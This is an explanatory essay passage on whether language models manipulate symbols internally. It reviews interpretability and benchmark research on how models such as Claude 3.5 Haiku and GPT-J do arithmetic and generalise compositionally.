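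Ordinary text probably falls between Li and Webb's extremes. Its vocabulary is enormous, but many words favour certain roles. For example, "police" is more often the subject of "arrest" than the object, so a model can often guess who arrested whom without using the grammar. This might be one reason the variables in Llama-3.1 70B keep traces of particular tokens. If so, a language model trained on text in which such words filled both roles equally often should have variables with fewer of these traces.

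## Where do models depart from symbol manipulation?

It is hard to say exactly what a symbol system should do with ordinary text, but arithmetic has familiar procedures. To add 36 and 59 in columns, one adds 6 and 9, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The procedure works for numbers of any length, so it is a good standard for comparison with a language model.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

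In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic traced the features that lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "36+59=" with "95". The model doesn't add in columns. It uses two paths at once:

1. The approximate path works with rough sizes. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The exact path works with last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5.
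3. The two results together favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

Consecutive numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the approximate path can be wrong by up to 4 without changing the answer. The tens digit comes from the rough size of the sum, and neither path carries a 1.

The exact path is fairly symbol-like. It uses a memorised table of single-digit sums, as people do when they add in columns. The feature for 6 plus 9 also works whatever the tens digits are, so the model processes the last digit as a separate part of the number.

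Anthropic's researchers found the same 6-plus-9 feature active in text that contains no written sums. In a list of citations, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6. One would expect a general operation to be reused in this way.

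The approximate path is much less symbol-like, because "near 92" covers a range of numbers and has no digits as parts. The two paths don't form a step that the model could repeat for each column, so they don't explain how it would add much longer numbers.

Ameisen and colleagues traced the features in a replacement model, in which a more interpretable network imitates the original MLPs. Interventions like the one on the journal's date support the trace, but it may omit part of the calculation because the imitation is imperfect.

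### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a number's vector is close to

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with T equal to 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix that converts the list into a vector of the model's usual length. The first entry places the number on a line, and each pair of a cosine and a sine places it on a circle that repeats every T numbers. A line and one circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase.

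As with the days of the week, adding numbers on a circle means adding angles. Here is 36 + 59, with each position given as a fraction of a full turn:

| Circle | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Odd |
| T = 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1, same as 0 | Multiple of 5 |
| T = 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5, same as 0.5 | Ends in 5 |
| T = 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | Last two digits are 95 |

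No step has to carry a 1. On the circle for T = 10, the sum goes past a full turn, which drops the extra ten. The circle for T = 100 and the line still include that ten.

In GPT-J, attention heads (mostly in layers 9 to 14) mainly move the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer.

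Patching showed that GPT-J uses a helical representation of numbers when it adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with one number changed, then replaced that number's vector with one for the original number. The original vector raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34. A fitted helix with nine components raised it by 7.21, and the nine directions along which the vectors varied most raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

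GPT-J got 19.5% of the sums wrong. When its wrong answer was a number, it was 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. A person adding in columns gets an answer 10 too low by forgetting to carry, which can happen only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. GPT-J's errors of this kind were not significantly more common in such sums. They seem to arise later, when the model converts the helix into an answer, because neurons that respond to the circle for T = 10 promote 85 and 105 along with 95.

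The helix has some properties of a symbol system. It applies one operation to any pair of numbers in its range, and the circle for T = 10 separates the last digit from the rest. But the numbers are points on a continuous shape, and the answer is the number that scores highest, with its neighbours scoring somewhat lower. The circles are still useful. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried adding along a straight line that fitted GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). For sums up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

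The helix may resemble Claude's two paths, with the small circles giving the last digit and the line giving the rough size. But it doesn't fully explain arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but couldn't isolate this step. The helix also explained less of the calculation in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, which probably uses other methods too.

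### Known words in new positions

Before researchers could trace such mechanisms, they looked for departures from symbol manipulation in models' behaviour. In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) trained small networks to translate English sentences into logical formulas. Some words appeared in only one grammatical role during training. For example, the networks saw "hedgehog" as a subject in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and later had to translate "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object.

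A transformer and two recurrent networks got 96 to 99% of ordinary test sentences right, but on 21 kinds of new combination the transformer averaged 35% and the recurrent networks 32% and 16%. New structures were harder than familiar words in new positions. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" were always objects in training, and accuracy was at or near zero when they became subjects. The networks also almost always failed when clauses were nested more deeply than in training. Making the transformer five times as large didn't help.

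The answer format caused some of the difficulty. *ReCOGS* (2023) reports that three incidental details of the formulas strongly affected scores, so a low score may not mean that a network misinterpreted the sentence.

These networks had about ten million weights and learned only from the test's own 24,155 training examples, so the results are weak evidence about current language models. Those models are trained on so much text that it is hard to find a familiar noun that appears in it only as a subject. Griffiths and colleagues note that language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in training, such as a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. They still see a gap between networks and people in compositional generalisation, but consider it smaller than ever.

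### Errors that grow with the number of steps

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. ChatGPT and GPT-4 got 55% and 59% of three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included all the steps.

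Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of a problem to pieces from their training data. The partial calculations needed for an answer had appeared in that data more often when the model got the answer right than when it got it wrong. The models also often got the first and last digits of a product right when the middle digits were wrong. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it without doing the rest of the multiplication.

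They also gave a mathematical argument. If each step goes wrong independently with probability ε and nothing corrects the errors, the chance of completing n steps correctly is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a calculation of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. The formula applies to any imperfect calculator whose errors go uncorrected, including a person with a pencil, so it doesn't show that a model lacks symbols.

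Current models have completed far longer chains of reasoning. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude in November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong and no errors were corrected, the chance of getting all 17 million right would be about 1 in 24 million. Lean makes proofs this long feasible by rejecting faulty steps, which the author can then correct.

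### Changed names, numbers and spelling

A procedure with variables should work equally well whether Sophie has 12 apples or Omar has 17. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school mathematics questions into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Changing numbers lowered accuracy more than changing names did, and adding an irrelevant clause lowered it by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

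But changing the names and numbers caused only a negligible drop in GPT-4o's performance, and later analysis found only weak evidence of an effect for many other models. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated that part of the study on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that accounts for versions of the same question being about equally hard. Performance changed significantly for only eight models. For five of these, the effect disappeared in all four other prompt formats tested.

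Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the remaining effects. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder without changing which operations a question requires, so the drop isn't clear evidence that a model can't follow the structure of a problem.

More capable models are less affected by such changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 original questions. Adding distracting information caused only GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to collapse, and changes of format and wording had little effect on the stronger models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrote competition problems in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while open models lost much more. When the text ran vertically in a snake pattern,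 Gemini's accuracy fell to 65% and the open model Qwen3's fell to nearly 1%.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 got 97% of school mathematics questions right when they were spelled correctly, 93% when they contained keyboard typos and 82% when they contained swapped letters. Extra reasoning before answering didn't make the model more robust to typos. This is poor evidence against symbol manipulation, because a Python interpreter certainly manipulates symbols and may reject a program over a single misspelled name. A misspelling also changes the tokens the model receives, so the model may have trouble recognising the words rather than reasoning about them.

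### Content effects in logic

Logical validity depends only on an argument's form. The argument "everything that flies has wings, bats have wings, so bats fly" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because replacing "bats" with "penguins" keeps the premises true and makes the conclusion false. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable, which psychologists call a content effect.

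Griffiths and colleagues (2025) note that language models show the same effect. This is a clearer departure from symbol manipulation than the others, because a system that responded only to form would judge the arguments about bats and penguins the same way. It may be related to the traces of particular tokens in the variables of Llama-3.1 70B. The effect isn't necessarily a design defect, since knowing what is usually true helps a great deal in predicting ordinary text.

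### Written symbols and internal symbols

A proof written in Lean is a symbolic object, and Lean's checker is a symbol system, so a model and the checker together can manipulate symbols very precisely. But a correct proof doesn't show what the model's internal vectors were like while it worked on the proof.

Writing out tokens can make up for imprecise activations. Before GPT-J answers "95", its vectors also give some support to 85 and 105. Once it has written "95", the next step can start from exactly that number. A model that writes out its reasoning also has more steps for a calculation, and its later tokens can attend to the intermediate results. The text works as an external memory of discrete symbols, even if the computation that produces each token is graded.

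A model's written steps can also differ from the computation that produced its answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but their trace of the calculation showed the two paths instead. The model had presumably learned this explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic, separately from learning to add. Similarly, Dziri and colleagues found that in multiplications of four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82% of the correct final answers followed written steps with at least one error, so those answers can't simply have come from the steps.

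A model's success at writing long proofs or programs is still some evidence about its internals, because the model has to keep track of what each name refers to, and this must affect its activations in some way. Testing whether it does this with fillers, roles and variables requires intervening on the activations, as in the edits that changed which function GPT-OSS applied in a Python program.

### Compositional vectors, uncompositional behaviour

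The hedgehog results pose a puzzle for McCoy and colleagues. Many studies have found that networks are bad at new combinations, but if networks build their vectors from fillers and roles, a network that has a vector for the filler "hedgehog" and one for the role "object" should be able to combine them.

Their suggested answer is that a network may develop compositional vectors only for the combinations it has met. They illustrate this with their thought experiment about leaving "queen" out of word2vec's training data. Suppose that training on the full data has produced these vectors (the numbers are invented):

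| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| man | (1, 0) |
| woman | (1, 1) |
| king | (3, 0) |
| queen | (3, 1) |

The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is exactly the vector for "queen". If "queen" had not appeared in the training data, its vector would have stayed at its random starting value, perhaps (−0.4, 0.7). The vectors for the familiar words would still be perfectly compositional, but the system would fail on "queen".

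This shows that compositional vectors don't guarantee compositional generalisation. It may not explain the hedgehog results, though, because a transformer, unlike a lookup table, applies the same matrices to "hedgehog" wherever the word appears, so some of what it learns about other objects should carry over.

One of Kim and Linzen's follow-up experiments suggests that this does happen. In the main experiment, the training data contained only one example sentence for a word like "hedgehog". When Kim and Linzen provided 100, still only in the familiar role, the networks got significantly better at using such words in new roles. In a lookup table of word-role pairs, more examples of "hedgehog" as a subject would not help with "hedgehog" as an object. The networks probably did worse in the main experiment partly because they had barely learned the word.

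McCoy and colleagues leave the question to future research. A direct test would be to withhold some combinations from a network's training, fit their formula to the vectors for the other combinations, and check whether it predicts the vectors for the withheld ones. If the formula fails, their answer is probably right. If it succeeds and the network still makes errors on the withheld combinations, the problem is in how later layers use the vectors.

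### Three explanations of the departures

Models might depart from symbol manipulation because their symbols are noisy, because graded computation is useful, or because they have no symbol system. These explanations predict different errors, and different results if a researcher removes the part of the vectors that a symbolic description leaves out.

| Explanation | Expected errors | Effect of removing the rest of the vector |
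|---|---|---|
| Noise in an approximate symbol system | Near misses that don't favour plausible answers and become rarer as the noise shrinks | Fewer errors |
| Useful graded computation | Errors towards what is usually true, mainly where that is misleading | Worse predictions, at least on ordinary text |
| No symbol system | Failures on problems unlike those in training, even when the form is familiar | Collapse, because the description captured little that the model uses |

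**Noise** could explain why rewording affects stronger models less, but so could the other explanations if those models had more relevant training. Noise only partly fits GPT-J's addition errors. Most of its wrong answers are near misses, but they are off by exactly 10 because of the shape of its number vectors. They are also more often too low than too high, which Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute to a general preference for smaller answers.

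Useful graded computation best explains content effects, which push models' answers towards what is believable. McCoy and colleagues also favour this explanation over noise, because graded computation could let a network combine systematic rules with the fuzzier statistical side of language. But in GPT-J, graded computation does the addition itself rather than supplementing a symbolic procedure.

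One possibility is that models **have no symbol system**. This fits the early failures on larger multiplications and new sentence structures, but it is hard to reconcile with two findings. The same 6-plus-9 feature works in sums, citations and astronomical tables, and editing fillers and roles changes GPT-OSS's answers as predicted about 90% of the time. Models may still lack a symbol system for particular tasks. For example, GPT-OSS's arithmetic was an exception in McCoy and colleagues' test with left-out filler-role pairs, though noise could also have caused that.

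McCoy and colleagues came closest to running the test in the last column when they replaced GPT-OSS's vectors with the formula's. Accuracy hardly changed on any of the six tasks, which is evidence against the first and third explanations. If the second explanation is right, the same replacement should do more harm on ordinary text, where plausibility and shades of meaning matter more. Researchers can't test this yet because they have no way to identify the roles in text that doesn't follow a template.
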